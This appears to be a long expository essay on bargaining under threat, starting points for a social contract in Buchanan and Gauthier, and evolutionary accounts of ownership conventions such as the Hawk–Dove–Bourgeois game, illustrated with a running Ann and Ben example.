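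A purely selfish player would never use this option, so the equilibrium approach predicts it will make no difference. If players could bind themselves to their threats, Nash's theory of threats would predict a large difference. In a round where the threatened player would get 60 without a deal and the other player 30, an even split of the surplus gives them 65 and 35, but with a binding threat they would get 45.5 and 54.5.

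Neither prediction held up. Players facing the option earned considerably less than players in groups without it, but those who held it did not generally earn more. Some players used the option. It led to more agreements, mostly in rounds where the pair would have had more in total by not agreeing. Announcing the threat helped only when the other side was bargaining unusually hard. Ann may therefore have reason to fear a spiteful threat even if Ben can't expect to profit from it.

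### Rules that discourage arming

Threats can also use up resources when nobody carries them out, because people prepare for a fight. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models two parties with claims to the same land. Each also has undisputed land and divides its labour between making guns and producing goods. More guns give a party a better chance of winning the disputed land in a fight. Each additional acre is worth less than the one before, so both parties would prefer a guaranteed share of the disputed land to a gamble on all of it that would give them the same amount on average.

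After arming, the parties settle by a rule they knew in advance. Anbarci and colleagues compared three such rules. "Split the surplus" gives both parties the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. "Equal sacrifice" has both give up the same amount from the best result each could hope for, which is the one that leaves the other just enough to prevent a fight. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls between these two.

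If the parties are identical, each gets half of the land under every rule, but they arm most heavily when they split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice. Both are therefore best off with equal sacrifice. When they split the surplus, a party that makes another gun gets the whole benefit of a stronger claim, while the lost production shrinks a surplus that both share. Under equal sacrifice, a gun helps its owner only by lowering the best result the rival could hope for, and it lowers the owner's best result too.

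Sometimes no rule was best for both parties, but in numerical examples this happened only when the parties were very different, and neither of the other two rules was ever best for both. Simulations of the Nash solution gave results closer to Kalai–Smorodinsky than to either extreme. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that diplomats who condemn threats while their governments buy weapons may be doing something useful if they help sustain a norm of giving threats little weight.

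The ranking depends on each extra piece of land being worth less than the last. Ann and Ben are dividing money, so all three rules give them the same deal, 60–40 from the peaceful fallback and 47.5–52.5 if Ben threatens the yard. A fallback fixed by their boundaries would discourage arming more than any of these rules, because having more guns wouldn't improve anyone's terms. But the model assumes that the parties keep to the agreed rule after they have armed, and Ann would need assurance that Ben would do the same.

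### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Bargainers who commit to incompatible demands may end up in a conflict that neither wanted. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a remedy in 2022, the safe Pareto improvement. The parties agree to change how they will act so that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been, whatever strategies they were going to use. Two states that would otherwise fight over a territory might instead hold a lottery for it, with each state's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war. However, they have to agree on those chances, and a state that expects to win the war might reject a lottery with equal odds. There may also be many such improvements to choose from.

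DiGiovanni and colleagues addressed these problems in 2024, in work summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*. They consider agents that can verify each other's commitments, such as computer programs that can read each other's source code. For any strategy an agent might consider, they construct a modified version that the agent would be at least as willing to adopt. If every agent uses its modified strategy, each is guaranteed at least what it would get in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no other would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The agents don't need to agree on what a fair deal would be.

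The result requires that no agent treat its own commitment as evidence of what the others will commit to. Every agent must find every commitment credible, and none may expect the others to bargain harder because it modified its own strategy. The agents must also know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, although the Center on Long-Term Risk believes extending the result to private information would be straightforward. The Center also acknowledges that transparency could make matters worse, since an aggressive commitment is more attractive when the other side can verify it.

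Modified strategies would guarantee that Ann and Ben avoid mutual destruction. If both carried out their threats, each would end up at −5, which is worse than the 0 a person would have after giving the other the whole 100. But the efficient outcome that Ann likes least is the one in which Ben takes everything, so she is guaranteed only 0, compared with the 30 she would have behind a fence that Ben respected.

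## Starting points for a social contract: the result of fighting or a ban on worsening others

Ann's 30 is safe only if Ben has a reason to leave her fence alone, such as a wall, a custom or a police force. Social contract theorists ask what reason he would have before any society had formed or anyone had agreed on rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the starting position in their theories to the no-agreement position in bargaining theory. The choice of starting position should therefore affect the terms of the social contract, as it affects the terms of Ann and Ben's deal.

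The economists Winston Bush and James Buchanan started the bargaining from whatever people would hold after fighting over each other's goods. The philosopher David Gauthier excluded from the starting point anything that people had gained by making others worse off. If Ben is able to rob Ann, for example, Bush and Buchanan would have her start with only what she could keep from him, while Gauthier would disregard his ability to rob her.

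### The natural distribution

Buchanan credited Bush with getting him and his colleagues interested in anarchy. In a recollection quoted by the Mises Institute, he says that nobody had seriously analysed it before and that Bush helped organise weekly workshops on it in 1972. One question was whether anarchy could settle into an equilibrium.

Econlib's *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of Buchanan's *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), starts with two people on separate islands. Neither has or needs any rights. Buchanan then puts them on the same island, where each can store food and take the other's. In his example, if they leave each other alone, one gets ten bananas for six units of effort and the other gets twelve for five. But this arrangement is not an equilibrium, because each would gain by raiding the other's stores. They therefore put more effort into attack and defence until neither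 would gain by changing the amount. Bush called the resulting division the "natural distribution".

Buchanan thought that something like property had now emerged, since both people could predict fairly closely what they would end up with. He argued that they could not have made a contract earlier, because they had no settled positions to bargain from. Now both can gain by agreeing to put less effort into fighting, without having to accept that the other has a right to anything.

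### A contest over 100

Suppose two people fight over 100, and each unit of effort by the stronger is as effective as *k* units by the weaker. If the stronger spends *x* and the weaker spends *y*, the stronger wins with probability

*kx*/(*kx* + *y*).

Each person raises their spending until one more unit adds only one unit to their expected winnings. The stronger reaches this point when 100*ky*/(*kx* + *y*)² = 1, and the weaker when 100*kx*/(*kx* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*, so each spends 100*k*/(1 + *k*)². The stronger can then expect to net 100*k*²/(1 + *k*)² and the weaker 100/(1 + *k*)².

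The last column of the table gives the deal if they agree not to fight and split the savings evenly.

| *k* | Each spends | Stronger nets | Weaker nets | Saved by not fighting | Deal (stronger, weaker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50, 50 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 75, 25 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 | 18 | 90, 10 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 99, 1 |

The shares in the deal are always in the ratio *k* to 1. The rights that people agree on from this starting point exactly match the balance of force, regardless of who produced the 100.

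The stronger party also has less to gain from peace as the gap in strength widens. Two equal parties each gain 25 by not fighting, but when *k* is 99, the stronger party gains less than 1. This is one reason people worry about bargaining with an AI system far more powerful than they are.

The model treats the 100 as fixed, although people who expect to lose most of their harvest may plant less. It also assumes both parties know *k*. If each believed they were three times as effective as the other, each would expect 56.25 from a fight, and no division of the 100 could give both that much. They might agree more easily on where a fence stands than on who would win.

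### Paying for a boundary

Buchanan saw no fundamental difference in the state of nature between letting people keep what they produce and any other division. He did think that letting people keep what they produce might be a Schelling point, because it is simple and everyone can identify it without much bargaining. But two people would settle on it only if both preferred it to the natural distribution.

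Suppose each person produced half of the 100. If they are equally strong, fighting leaves them with 25 each, so both would rather keep the 50 they made. If one is nine times as effective, that person nets 81 by fighting, which is better than keeping 50. Once *k*, the ratio of their effectiveness, exceeds about 2.4, the stronger party does worse by respecting the line between their harvests than by fighting, however obvious the line is. A strong wall might still make the line acceptable to both by lowering *k* for an attacker.

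Buchanan's solution for such cases was a transfer. In the earlier example of profitable theft, Ann was left with 5 and Ben with 25, so Ben would not agree to live on the 10 he makes himself. But if Ann gives him 20 of her 30, she has 10 and he has 30. Both then have 5 more than they would if he stole, so he can agree to respect what she has left.

This resembles protection money, though Buchanan described it as a redistribution that gives both sides an acceptable basis for property. If Ann and Ben then bargain over their joint project starting from 10 and 30, they reach the same 40–60 deal as when Ben could steal, so a secure fence has not increased Ann's share.

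If the differences in strength are larger, the strong might kill everyone else, or they might prefer to let the weak work and then take nearly everything. In that second case, the Econlib chapter says, the disarmament agreement could resemble a slave contract, in which the weak produce goods for the strong and keep a little more than they could secure in anarchy. Buchanan included this case to make his theory fully general. He wanted to explain how rights could emerge among self-interested people without assuming that they started as equals.

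He allowed that people might have inhibitions against theft. If these were strong enough, the natural distribution would leave everyone with what they produced. Economists have since studied in laboratories whether people have such inhibitions. Liberty Fund (2013) quotes Buchanan as saying in 2004 that he and his colleagues had perhaps been too influenced by the presumption that their behavioural hypotheses had an empirical basis.

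### Dividing the surplus by strength

In the contest over 100, the parties split the savings from peace evenly, so strength affects only the starting point. Esteban and Sákovics (2008) argue in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* that strength should also affect how the savings are divided.

They give the example of two siblings who have inherited ten euros. If the siblings go to court, they will waste seven on lawyers' fees and similar costs, leaving two for the sibling with the better lawyer and one for the other. Neither will accept less, so they can agree on those amounts immediately. If a fight over the remaining seven euros would waste four and again leave them with two and one, they can then agree on at least four and two in total.

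Repeating the reasoning leaves less and less to argue about, until the stronger sibling has 20/3 euros and the weaker has 10/3. An even split of the original seven-euro surplus would have given them 5.5 and 4.5. In simple cases like this one, where every smaller dispute would go the same way as the first, the parties divide the whole amount in proportion to what they would get from conflict.

In the contest with *k* = 9, fighting leaves the parties with 81 and 1. Dividing the total in that proportion gives them about 98.8 and 1.2, while splitting the savings from not fighting evenly gives them 90 and 10. The two divisions differ so much because each unit of effort costs the same in that contest. In Esteban and Sákovics's version, each extra unit costs more than the last. If costs rise with the cube of effort, for example, fighting leaves the parties with 87 and 7, and proportional shares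 are about 93 and 7.

The two approaches also differ on whether a wasteful conflict helps the weaker party. An even split of the surplus favours the weaker party when fighting would destroy much of the stakes, because avoiding the fight then leaves more surplus to divide equally. Under Esteban and Sákovics's rule, the amount wasted doesn't matter by itself. If a fight would always destroy the same fraction of the stakes and divide the rest two to one, the agreement is two to one whether that fraction is a tenth or nine-tenths.

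Unlike Nash's theory of threats, this approach doesn't need an umpire to enforce threats, because the fight is what the parties would actually choose after the talks failed, as in Diffractor's proposal. But every partial agreement has to hold during a later fight. The siblings must leave the first three euros out of the lawsuit even if they never settle the other seven. Esteban and Sákovics think this is realistic because breaking such an agreement is visible and would provoke a wider fight. They note that countries at war sometimes agree not to bomb civilian targets. The argument seems weaker when one side could win the wider fight with little harm to itself.

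They present this as an account of the agreements people can reach, whatever its moral merits. They think any moral criticism should be aimed at the initial conditions that give one side more power. Gauthier made such a criticism part of his theory of the contract.

### Gauthier's proviso

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier rejected both the outcome of fighting and Harsanyi's threat-based position as starting points for the social contract. He replaced them with what he called the Lockean proviso. John Locke had held that people who take land for themselves must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier's version forbids bettering one's own position through interaction that worsens another's. He also stated it more broadly, as a ban on worsening someone's position except when necessary to avoid worsening one's own.

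To decide whether Ben has made Ann worse off, Gauthier compares her position with what she could have expected without him, which is 30. If Ben takes some of it, he gains by making her worse off, so the proviso forbids theft. If he only declines to work with her, she still has 30, and he has done nothing wrong. The same test distinguishes a baker who keeps his loaf, leaving a hungry customer no worse off than if he had never existed, from a vandal who makes her worse off by threatening to wreck her yard. The ROSE value treats the two much alike.

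Gauthier derived rights from this comparison in steps. If nobody else were around, you would have full use of your body and abilities. Anyone who forces you to work for them benefits by making you worse off than that, so the proviso gives you an exclusive right to your own person. If you plant a field and someone else takes the crop, they profit from labour you have lost, so you have a claim to the crop or full compensation.

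Land is harder, because a person who encloses a field takes away other people's chance to use it. Gauthier allowed exclusive ownership if it left the others no worse off, for instance because the owner farmed the land more productively and traded with them. *Liberties, Not Rights* argues that this derivation fails, and that Gauthier's principles give people extensive liberties to use physical things but relatively few rights to stop others from interfering.

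On Buchanan's island, if Ann and Ben pick bananas from the same wild trees, each leaves fewer for the other. But Ben would pick the same bananas if Ann weren't there, so he doesn't gain by making her worse off. This suggests that the proviso protects Ann's body and the vegetables she has grown better than it protects a fence around the wild trees.

Gauthier's proviso can also permit harm that crosses a boundary. In his example, people upstream dump waste that kills the fish others depend on downstream. They would dump it even if nobody lived downstream, so they don't benefit from the harm. The proviso allows the dumping while the two groups have no dealings with each other, but once they begin to trade or cooperate, Gauthier requires the polluters to bear the cost. A rule of respect for boundaries would presumably have required the downstream group's consent from the start.

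### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier needs to explain why self-interested people would accept a proviso that may leave some of them with less than they could take. He answers that they can't expect others to willingly keep a bargain that starts from theft. *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post on the book, quotes his response to someone who seizes what he has produced and then proposes a deal: "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply."

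He illustrates the point with a society of masters and slaves. The masters hold the slaves by force, which is costly for the masters and painful for the slaves. Both groups would be better off if the masters freed the slaves and the slaves went on serving them voluntarily, so they agree to this. Once free, however, the slaves see no reason to keep serving, because they accepted the bargain only to escape coercion.

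How long the deal lasts depends on what the masters give up. Suppose the masters were nine times as effective at fighting, and the two sides settled on 90 and 10. If freedom makes the slaves as strong as the masters, a new fight would leave each side with 25, so the former slaves would gain by breaking the agreement. But if the masters keep their advantage, a new fight would leave the former slaves with only 1, so they would do better to keep serving. By the same calculation, breaking the agreement pays only if the masters' advantage has fallen below about 2.2 to 1. The stability argument therefore holds only if the two sides are roughly equal in power after the deal.

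An agreement that satisfies the proviso can fail in the same way. If two people each made 50, and neither may profit by harming the other, each keeps 50. But if one of them is nine times as effective at fighting, that person could net 81 by fighting instead. If an agreement is bad because somebody will later want to break it, this one is bad too, though here the stronger party is the one who will want to break it.

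Enforcement can also keep an unfair contract in place. Buchanan thought two people might keep an agreement because each knew the other would retaliate. In a large group, people don't expect their own conduct to affect everybody else's, so they have an incentive to cheat, and the group needs an enforcer. He acknowledged that there was no obvious way to control the enforcer. If masters freed their slaves but kept control of the police, they would have much less to fear from the people they had freed.

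Gauthier accepted that cooperation can continue without the proviso, but thought it would tend to be unstable and would depend on ideology, entrenched historical factors or unequal technology. In his view, these undermined the equal rationality of the parties, on which an impartial morality depends. This is a reason to call the masters' arrangement unjust, but it doesn't give the masters a self-interested reason to end it while their weapons still work.

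Buchanan can explain the freed slaves' behaviour without the proviso. In Econlib's *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, the next chapter of his book, he argues that people will accept a set of rights if it falls within the range they could expect from renegotiating. This range depends on real or perceived differences between people, so it varies between communities and over time. When the masters lose their advantage, the old terms fall outside the former slaves' range. For equals in the contest over 100, the new deal would be 50–50.

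### Whether refusing an unfair deal pays

Gauthier's argument that people would accept the proviso relies on a disposition he called narrow compliance. A narrowly compliant person willingly keeps fair agreements with others who do the same, but not agreements that build in the results of coercion. A broadly compliant person keeps any agreement that is better than none. The dispute is over which disposition serves a person better.

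Suppose the weaker of two people will keep only a 50–50 deal, and the stronger knows this before choosing whether to fight. If *k* is 1.5, fighting would leave the stronger with 36 and the weaker with 16. Evenly splitting the savings from not fighting would give them 60 and 40. But the stronger would rather accept 50 than fight for 36, so the weaker gains 10 by holding out for equality. If *k* is 9, the stronger would rather fight for 81 than accept 50, and the weaker ends up with 1 instead of the 10 that a broadly compliant person would have received. Holding out for equality works only when *k* is below about 2.4.

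Even then, the stronger might be just as committed to accepting no less than 60. Each could call their own demand fair, and they would again be competing to commit first. Narrow compliance therefore needs a standard of fairness that both sides already share.

Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman also criticised the idea of narrow compliance, in an essay reprinted in *Contractarianism and Rational Choice*, Peter Vallentyne's 1991 collection on Gauthier's book. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, accepts that the problem is real and proposes a friendly amendment to the definition. A better definition could make the disposition more coherent, but it would not change the payoffs of a much stronger party who doesn't need others' willing cooperation.

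Viminitz (2016), in *Getting the Baseline Right*, agrees with Gauthier that it would be irrational to comply with an agreement that makes you worse off, but disagrees about what the agreement should be compared with. Gauthier compares it with a world in which the parties never met. Viminitz thinks the parties should compare it with what will happen if they fail to agree, and notes that the difference can be a matter of life and death. If Ben can profit by stealing from Ann, she would have 30 if she had never met him but will have only 5 if their talks fail. A self-interested Ann would accept a deal that gave her 20, even though Gauthier would say it made her worse off.

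Self-interest therefore gives people a reason to accept the proviso when they are roughly equal in power and need each other's willing cooperation. For other cases, Gauthier has to assume that a fair bargain must begin from an impartial position. Lehning, in *Right Constraints?*, points out that Gauthier's theory treats rights as the basis of the agreement, so it does not derive them from a contract. Lehning explains that Gauthier did this because any unfairness in the starting position is likely to carry over into the outcome.

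Although Buchanan disagreed with Gauthier over the starting position, he shared Gauthier's vision of a liberal society and thought Gauthier's book largely succeeded as an argument that people should adopt its moral stance. But he concluded that it failed to ground a liberal order in rational choice. He thought the theory offered some hope that people do in fact choose as Gauthier recommends.

Gauthier revised his account in 2013, for the book's twenty-fifth anniversary. He had originally argued that rational people are "constrained maximizers", who pursue their own interests but keep fair agreements with others disposed to do the same. He replaced this with "Pareto optimization", in which people aim for efficient outcomes, and he also changed his rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. Pareto optimization gives the masters and slaves a reason to stop wasting resources on coercion, but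 it doesn't settle whether they should divide the 100 equally or 90–10, since under either division neither side can gain without the other losing.

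## Ownership conventions and why boundaries become focal points

Buchanan and Gauthier wrote about people who can make agreements, but biologists have recorded something like respect for ownership in animals that can't, from sea urchins to mammals. The animal that reached a place first tends to keep it, sometimes without a fight. If this can happen without contracts or police, Ann's fence might deter Ben for the same reasons.

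### The Hawk–Dove game

In the 1970s, the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues began using game theory to study such contests. The payoffs in their games are changes in an animal's expected number of offspring. The animals don't have to work out which behaviour is best, because behaviour that leads to more offspring becomes more common. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when a whole population follows it, no rare alternative can do better.

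In the Hawk–Dove game, two equally strong animals compete for a resource. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove only displays, and retreats if the other attacks. Suppose the resource is worth 4 and an injury is worth −6. Two Hawks each have an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 6, so each averages −1. Two Doves each get the resource half the time, so each averages 2.

| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
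|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

A Hawk does very well among Doves, and a Dove does better among Hawks than another Hawk would. The population settles where two-thirds of the animals play Hawk, or each animal plays Hawk two-thirds of the time. Both strategies then earn about 0.67 per contest, because a Dove meets another Dove only a third of the time and gets nothing otherwise.

Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, considered contests over a resource in which the two animals differ in some way that both can see, such as which of them found it first. They assumed that this difference didn't affect who would win a fight or how much either would gain. Animals can then follow the Bourgeois strategy, which is to fight as the owner and give way as the intruder.

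Neither Hawks nor Doves can spread in a Bourgeois population if every animal is the owner in half of its contests. Bourgeois animals earn 4 as owners and 0 as intruders, for an average of 2, and nobody gets hurt. An invading Hawk also earns 4 as an owner, but as an intruder it has to fight and averages −1, so it earns 1.5 overall. An invading Dove earns 2 as an owner, because the intruder also only displays, and 0 as an intruder, for an average of 1.

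The same reasoning could keep Ben from raiding Ann. Suppose he would gain 20 of Ann's 30 if he won the fight and lose 30 if she won. With even odds, he would lose 5 on average. If he expects Ann to fight, he does better not to raid, so Ann would actually get 30 and Ben 10 if their talks failed.

### The rule that intruders win

Nothing in these payoffs favours the owner. Suppose instead that every owner gives way and every intruder fights. The population still averages 2, an invading Hawk still earns 1.5 and an invading Dove still earns 1. A lone Bourgeois animal averages −1 as an owner, because it fights an intruder that also fights, and 2 as an intruder, because it displays to an owner that also displays. Its overall average is 0.5, the same as a lone follower of the reverse rule would earn in a Bourgeois population.

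Any difference that both animals can see could settle the contest. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, give the example of a rule that whoever is facing the sun gives way. The game explains why a population might settle its contests by convention, but not why that convention would protect boundaries.

It also doesn't explain why Ann would fight if Ben crossed the fence anyway. Once he had shown he would fight, she would do better to give way than to fight an equal. The convention works because he expects her to resist, so something has to make her resistance believable.

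Maynard Smith and Parker thought that animals were unlikely to evolve rules favouring the side with less to gain. An owner has often spent time exploring its territory or building a nest, and so has more to lose than a newcomer. They modelled this with a waiting contest, in which the animal prepared to wait longer wins. A rule favouring either the animal with more to gain or the one with less can be stable once a population follows it, but only the first can begin to spread in a population that ignores the difference.

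### When an intruder does better to fight

The Bourgeois strategy stops being stable once the value of the resource exceeds the loss from an injury. If the resource is worth 8 and an injury still sets a Hawk back 6, two equally strong Hawks average 1 each, so an intruder gains by fighting. A Hawk invading a Bourgeois population then averages 4.5, compared with 4 for the Bourgeois players.

Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, explains how much this differs from the economist Harold Demsetz's well-known theory that people develop property rights when resources become valuable enough to justify the trouble. If property began as a convention for avoiding fights, a rise in the value of resources could instead destroy it. Both could be true, since a society might lose an informal convention as the stakes rose and then build courts to replace it.

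Unequal strength can also break the convention. Write *V* for the value of the resource, *C* for the cost of losing and *w* for the intruder's chance of winning. Fighting beats retreating when

*wV* − (1 − *w*)*C* > 0, or *w* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

With values of 4 and 6, the threshold is 0.6. The figures in Ben's raid, 20 and 30, give the same threshold, so he would cross the fence if he had more than a 60% chance of beating Ann. A convention can therefore protect an owner who is somewhat weaker than the intruder, but not one who is much weaker.

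The threshold depends on how much losing would harm the intruder. If the resource is still worth 4 but losing does 36 units of harm, the intruder needs a 90% chance of winning. If losing does only 1 unit of harm, a 20% chance is enough. Overwhelming strength often makes winning more likely and losing less harmful, and both effects can undermine a boundary.

Maynard Smith and Parker found that above the threshold, when animals know which of them is stronger, the only stable rule is that the weaker one gives way, even if it was there first. Below the threshold, fighting would be risky enough for both animals that they could settle the contest by either strength or ownership.

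Ownership may be better at settling contests because it can be easier to see. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish a sign that predicts the winner poorly from one that the animals often misread. Horn size could settle contests even if it predicted the winner poorly, as long as both animals could see whose horns were larger. If they often misjudged this, each might think its own were larger, and they would fight.

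### Intruders with nothing to lose

The zoologist Alan Grafen pointed out in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* (1987) that respect for ownership changes the payoffs on which it depends. He considers long-lasting territories that animals need in order to breed and that rarely fall vacant. If everyone respects ownership, a territory is worth more because its owner can expect to keep it. An animal without one has almost no chance of breeding, so it loses little even if it is fatally injured.

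Suppose that respect for ownership raises the value of a territory from 4 to 5 and lowers what an intruder loses if defeated from 6 to 3. An intruder as strong as the owner would then gain 1 on average by fighting, and the convention would collapse. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. In the extreme case, a landless animal has no other prospect of breeding and should fight even if it has only a small chance of winning.

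The effect arises whenever a rule ensures that some individuals will lose every contest for the rest of their lives. A rule that smaller adults defer to larger ones can do this, because a small adult stays small. If the young defer to older animals instead, they can wait their turn, and they would risk losing it by fighting. A rule favouring the young fails because old animals would lose every future contest and so have no reason to hold back.

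Ben makes 10 behind his own fence, so he is not a desperado. But if Ann's family had fenced all the good land before he was born, he would have much less reason to respect the fences. By this reasoning, leaving him "enough, and as good", as Locke required, would make the owners' property safer as well as fairer.

Grafen thought the Bourgeois strategy could be stable only where the outcome of a single fight wasn't very important. He also warned that intruders may seem more respectful than they are. An animal that tests several owners, retreats from most of them and then fights the weakest will appear to give way in nearly every encounter.

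### Letting the population determine the stakes

Kokko and colleagues accept that the value of a territory and the cost of fighting can't be fixed numbers. They also noticed that an owner who loses its territory becomes as desperate as the intruder was, so Grafen's argument doesn't by itself imply that one side will be more aggressive than the other.

In their model, owners breed until they die or lose their territory. Animals without a territory, called floaters, wander until they find a vacancy or displace an owner. When a floater meets an owner, either may fight or hold back, and losing a fight is sometimes fatal. How long owners keep their territories, how many floaters there are and how often vacancies appear depend on how the animals behave.

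In this model, the reverse rule, under which intruders win, is stable whenever complete respect for ownership is. This holds even when the model includes the problem that Maynard Smith had suggested would make the reverse rule fail, which is that animals would keep displacing one another and never have time to breed.

Kokko and colleagues then asked which outcome a population would reach if everyone always fought at the start. They tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and encounter rates. Complete or partial respect for ownership evolved in 592 cases, and everyone went on fighting in 398. The reverse rule evolved in only 10 cases. In those cases, the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times the floaters' rate.

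Ownership has this advantage because frequent fighting by floaters gives the surviving floaters more reason to wait. More floaters die, so the survivors face less competition for vacancies. When owners fight back, however, fewer floaters are left to challenge them, which makes a territory more worth defending.

This result answers Michael Mesterton-Gibbons's 1992 objection that ownership as a pure convention could not explain why owners win more often than intruders. Kokko and colleagues point out that several previous models, including his, had built in some advantage for owners. Their own model gives owners no advantage at the start, and differences in strength only reinforce the pattern. In one example, floaters challenge owners in about 40% of encounters when all the animals are equally strong, and in about 23% when some are strong enough to beat the rest every time.

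Respect for ownership failed to evolve in about two-fifths of the cases even when nobody was stronger than anyone else, so different agents could face the same sort of problem without ending up with the same rule. We can't infer from these counts how often respect for ownership evolves in nature, because they depend on the ranges of death rates and risks from which the researchers drew.

### Why people might settle on possession

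People can adopt a convention much faster than animals can evolve one. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume gave an early account of how they might do so. Each person leaves the other's goods alone because he expects the same in return, and both come to rely on this. Hume compared it to two men who row a boat in time with each other without having promised to.

Hume saw that people also need to know whose goods are whose. He rejected giving each thing to whoever could use it best, because several people might have equally good claims and would argue about them. He thought the natural way to begin was for everyone to keep what they already had. In his view, people readily connect an object with the person who holds it, and the same habit of mind leads them to connect the fruit of a garden with the garden's owner.

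Krier contrasts accounts in which people deliberately design property rights with accounts in which they converge on them without a plan. He thinks the second kind better explains why something anyone could take from a common stock would belong to whoever took it. If each person expected a possessor to resist and others to hold back, they could all arrive at this rule separately.

The economist Robert Sugden developed Hume's idea in *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986). He argued that people learn conventions from experience and extend them by analogy, so a rule that works in one setting stands out when they meet a similar problem. For instance, people who let the first arrival keep a seat would find it natural to do the same with a parking space. A rule based on possession spreads easily this way because in most disputes over a thing, someone already possesses it.

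An ownership convention may emerge only when there are conflicts for it to resolve. DeScioli and Wilson's *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property* reports a virtual foraging experiment in which a first-arrival convention emerged when food came in patches, but not when it was evenly spread and damaging fights were rare.

Experimenters have often found an endowment effect, meaning that people value an object more once it is theirs. One common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than we would enjoy gaining it. *The evolution of private property* (Gintis, 2007) draws on the Hawk–Dove–Bourgeois game to model the endowment effect as a form of respect for property that can exist without courts or police.

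In the original game, suppose the owner values the resource at 8 because she already has it, the intruder values it at 4, and an injury is worth −6 to either of them. Fighting an equally strong intruder is now worth an average of 1 to the owner, while giving way is worth 0. She will fight whatever the intruder does, so the intruder's best response is to retreat. The reverse rule, where the owner retreats, is no longer stable. The owner's resistance is believable because she would rather fight than leave.

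In *An Economic Theory of the Evolutionary Emergence of Property Rights*, Eswaran and Neary (2014) present a model in which resources are scarce, others can contest what someone has produced, and people evolve to put a higher value on things they possess or have made. People in the model put more effort into keeping these things than an intruder puts into taking them.

But the person who has something may not be the person who produced it. If Ben steals vegetables that Ann grew, his attachment to what he now holds could make him defend them as stubbornly as she would have. Loss aversion favours the present possessor, so it protects a boundary only if the possessor is the person whose boundary it is.

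There is also some doubt about how general the tendency is. Econlib (2013), summarising Gintis's argument, describes the endowment effect as widespread in the animal kingdom, even among butterflies, but Evonomics (2016) cautions that patterns of human behaviour are sometimes less widespread than people with an evolutionary theory would like to believe. If the effect depends on a species' history or a person's upbringing, it gives agents with a different history no reason to converge on possession.

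### Refusing even a small tribute

David Friedman explains Ann's resistance without relying on loss aversion. In *A Positive Account of Property Rights* (1994), he begins with a problem in Bush's idea that people could escape anarchy by signing a contract. Nobody enforces contracts in anarchy, so it isn't clear what signing one would change.

Friedman argues that an obvious boundary can serve as a focal point. Two farmers who are roughly equal in their power to attack and defend will probably settle on a line such as a stream between their farms, with neither paying the other. If one then demands a small tribute, the other can credibly refuse, even if fighting would be worse than paying, because the stream is the kind of stopping place that Schelling described.

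Suppose Ben demands 2 a year, and a fight would cost Ann 10. If she were certain that he would never ask for more, she would pay only 8 over the first four years, which is less than the cost of a fight. But if each payment encouraged him to raise his demand by 2 the following year, she would pay 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 = 20 over the same period. Whether she should resist depends on what she expects to follow the first payment, and the stream matters because it affects that expectation.

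Schelling had made a similar argument about poison gas. Armies could have allowed it only in defence, or only against soldiers, but each limit would have raised further questions. "No gas" was simple enough for enemies to recognise without negotiating. A rule against crossing a fence without consent has the same advantage over a rule allowing a few crossings a year.

Friedman recognised that the fear of further demands can't explain every refusal. An aggressor might keep the payment secret and commit himself to asking for no more. Even then, Ann might benefit from being the sort of person who never gives in, as she might when Ben threatens her yard. She would do best to pretend to be that sort of person and give in if the pretence failed. But people are not very good at lying about their characters, so she may have to become someone who really will fight, even though she will sometimes lose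 more by fighting than by paying.

Cato Unbound's *A Positive Account of Rights* (2010) compares respect for boundaries to territorial behaviour in birds and fish. A territorial animal fights more desperately the further a trespasser comes in, which gives the trespasser a reason to turn back. Friedman's later version of the argument, also titled *A Positive Account of Rights*, adds that a fight to the death is a loss for both sides unless the trespasser is much stronger.

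Even between equals, Ben could try to become the sort of person who always carries out his threats. Friedman knew that a reputation for extortion might be as useful as a reputation for resisting it, but he thought the focal point gave the person resisting an advantage. When Ann defends the stream, both of them know what she is defending and where she will stop. Ben's demand for 2 a year has no special status, since he could as easily have demanded 3.

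This works only while tribute is a departure from what people expect. Friedman says that an agreement becomes a focal point of its own once it is made. In his example, an orchard owner offers someone with an axe a bushel of apples to cut down a tree that shades the orchard, then refuses to pay. The person with the axe is no stronger than before, but a threat to cut down the orchard is now more believable because it would restore what they had agreed.

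The same could happen with tribute. Friedman includes a right to tribute among the arrangements two people might agree on when they leave the state of nature. If Ann's grandparents agreed to give Ben's grandparents a tenth of every harvest, that share might now be as conspicuous as the stream. Ann would resist any increase, and Ben would resist any reduction for the same reason.

Friedman's remarks about the state show that people live with arrangements like this. He regards a tax collector as morally equivalent to a thief, but he pays the tax collector and would fight the thief. He would also go quietly with a police officer who arrested him for a crime he hadn't committed, but would fight one who tried to rob his house. In each pair, he gives way or resists according to what he expects others to accept, even though both people take something from him without his consent. A stable set of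 expectations can therefore include regular crossings of a person's boundaries.

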